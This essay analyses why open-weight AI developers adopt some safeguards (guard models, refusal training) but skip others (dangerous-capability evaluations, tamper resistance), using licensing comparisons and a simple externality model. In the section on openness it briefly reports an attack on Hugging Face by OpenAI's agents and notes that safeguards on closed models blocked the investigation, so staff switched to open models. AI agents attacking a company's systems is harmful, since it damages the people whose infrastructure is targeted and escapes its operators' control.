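Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning "a necessary step" for open-weight release, and cite OpenAI's work on gpt-oss as an example. They use GLM-5.3 to illustrate staged access, but don't claim that Z.ai tested it this way before release. The framework makes recommendations and includes no promise by Z.ai to apply them to its next model.

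Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed models, standardised tests for those that match them, and "simplified evaluation" for those well below. Open models have usually trailed closed ones by months, so few would have needed the most intensive testing. A developer that wants to release quickly can argue that its model belongs in a lower category.

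### DeepSeek and Alibaba

The evidence on competition at DeepSeek and Alibaba comes mostly from release timing. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety tests, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models without comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the two companies may also have judged their releases safe.

This sequence fits companies racing to keep up, but it doesn't show that either company dropped a test to meet a deadline, and OpenAI had rivals too. Better evidence would be an internal schedule, the size of a safety team, or an account from somebody who had asked for more time. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its first reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, and the paper with the safety appendix appeared almost eight months later, on 17 September, so the company didn't treat safety documentation as a condition of release.

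Licensing makes speed more important for DeepSeek. Its permissive terms let any company host its models and sell access without paying, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Other hosts can soon offer the same model, perhaps more cheaply, so much of the commercial benefit probably comes from being early and well known. Meta's more restrictive licence for Muse Spark Open requires any business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model.

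Meta could use such agreements to require large hosts to run a guard model, though nothing in the Financial Express article suggests that it does. DeepSeek has given up this option in exchange for wider use. A licence like Meta's could put filters in front of many ordinary users without changing the weights, but an attacker could ignore it.

If the competition explanation is right, companies with secure closed products should test their open models more. OpenAI's behaviour fits this prediction, but Alibaba's and Google's don't. Alibaba sells some of its Qwen-Max models only through its cloud, so a delay to an open release should hurt it less than it would hurt DeepSeek. Yet SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer with a full set of published dangerous-capability tests for a frontier text model. Google has an even stronger closed business, and Casper and colleagues found no tampering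 evaluation for Gemma 3.

### The case from openness

Developers who defend open weights argue mainly that people must be able to inspect and change the models they depend on. More than 70 companies argued in the July 2026 letter that open models "broaden defensive capability, increase transparency, and allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated", CBS News reports.

The companies behind such statements also have commercial interests in openness. Google and Microsoft signed the letter, and both offer Muse Spark Open to customers through their cloud services. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI. Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed, however. These interests are a reason to examine what each argument would rule out, though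 they don't make the arguments wrong.

A guard model is compatible with openness because anyone can examine its weights, rewrite its policy, replace it or share an improved version. In the Muse Glimmer model card, Meta recommends that developers add guardrails "as required or appropriate" for their own use, leaving the choice to them. Anyone can also leave the guard out, but Tse and colleagues value it partly because other developers can build on it.

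Tamper resistance conflicts with openness because it limits what people can do with their own copy of a model. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why this might matter. CBS News reported that Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked their attempts at reverse engineering because the work resembled an attack. The company turned to open models instead. If those models had come with equally strict refusals that nobody could remove, Hugging Face would have had the same problem.

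A developer could answer this by making only some safeguards durable. A company defending its servers needs to analyse malicious code, but it doesn't need help growing a pathogen. Tamper resistance limited to biology would not affect most users, though vaccine researchers could still fairly object. The example therefore supports caution about durable cyber refusals, but it only weakly supports leaving every dangerous subject unprotected.

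Openness gives developers no comparable reason to avoid evaluations, because they don't restrict users. Publishing the results makes a release more open, since users learn more about the model. Tse and colleagues treat openness as a spectrum that depends on how much a developer shares, including documentation as well as weights. Meta similarly lists preparedness reports, research papers and model weights among the things it shares for transparency.

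The best argument against dangerous-capability evaluations is that a bad result could lead a government or the developer to keep the weights private, so a committed supporter of openness might prefer not to create that evidence. But this is an objection to restrictions on release, and a developer who acts on it is protecting openness by withholding information from the public. The letter's signatories don't take this position. They acknowledged that open weights carry real risks, which is hard to reconcile with refusing to measure them.

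### Shieldstral and what customers want

Mistral's guard model, Shieldstral, shows how easily safety work can double as product work. On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which it presented as industry leaders uniting for AI safety and security. Mistral was an inaugural member. Eight days later, Mistral released Shieldstral, which lets each customer write its own moderation policy and is licensed for commercial use.

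Mistral introduced its guard, Shieldstral, with questions that a company selling a chatbot would ask, such as whether an image is safe to show to a minor. It also mentioned that it had built Shieldstral entirely on Forge, its platform for training custom models. The guard is free, but it advertises Forge, which Mistral sells. The announcement doesn't discuss biological weapons or any other catastrophic misuse.

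Customer demand therefore explains Shieldstral's design better than concern about severe harm does. It also helps explain why Mistral was offering moderation in 2025 without further capability tests. However, Mistral has published no sales figures or customer statements about Shieldstral, so the evidence for demand comes from how the company markets it. Concern for ordinary users could have produced the same product, since parents and company lawyers both want a chatbot that doesn't show children violent images.

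The alliance is weak evidence of wider safety work. Mistral used its membership as an occasion to release a filter, but filters were already the safeguard that open-weight developers published most readily. If the alliance also leads its members to publish capability tests, it will have produced safety work that customers weren't already paying for.

### Who benefits and who pays

The pattern at Mistral reflects a more general difference in incentives. A company that installs a filter gets most of the benefit, because its own chatbot produces fewer embarrassing responses. If an evaluation prevents the release of a model that could help with a biological attack, the benefit goes to potential victims anywhere in the world, few of whom are the developer's customers. Similarly, a developer that adds tamper resistance pays for the research and accepts any loss of quality, while most of the protection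 goes to people who don't use the model.

Economists call such benefits externalities. Let *B* be the benefit that a developer gets from a safeguard, including extra sales and a better reputation. Let *C* be the cost of the work and *D* the profit it loses through delay. A developer that considers only its own profit adopts the safeguard if

*B* > *C* + *D*.

The benefit to everyone else, *E*, doesn't appear in this condition. Society also counts the delay differently. When customers move to a rival, the developer's loss is partly the rival's gain, so the cost to society is some smaller amount *D*′. The safeguard is worth having if

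*B* + *E* > *C* + *D*′.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough biology evaluation costs $1 million and earns the developer $0.5 million through a better reputation. It also delays the release by a month, costing the developer $10 million in profit, $8 million of which goes to rivals. The evaluation is worth $5 million to the public. The developer would lose $10.5 million by testing, although society would gain $2.5 million. If every competitor had to run the same test and accept the same delay, the developer would not lose the $8 million to rivals, and its total loss would fall to $2.5 million.

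For a filter, *B* is large and *C* is small. *D* is close to zero because a separate team can build the filter while the main model trains. The same reasoning implies that developers will adopt refusal training as long as it doesn't annoy customers.

The argument is weaker for cheap automated tests, such as public hacking challenges, because *C* and *D* are both tiny, so even a small benefit should be enough to justify running them. Most developers still didn't publish such results, which suggests that they either saw no benefit or were deterred by another drawback.

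One possible cost of testing is that the developer may have to act on a bad result. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that a test will force it to shelve a model worth $200 million. The expected loss is $10 million, far more than the price of the test. If the developer could offer the model as a hosted service instead and keep $150 million of that value, the expected loss would drop to $2.5 million. These figures are also invented, but they show how the risk of a bad result can make a test look expensive even when it costs almost nothing to run, and why the option of hosting a model might make a developer more willing to test it.

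Events in 2026 are consistent with this. Meta promised tampering tests in the policy it published with its first closed model. Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3, which it released in stages. DeepSeek promised to test models without the protections used on its hosted versions, in a policy that distinguished hosting a model from releasing its weights. But regulators and critics were pressing developers about the same risks at the time, and models were becoming more capable, which could also explain these steps.
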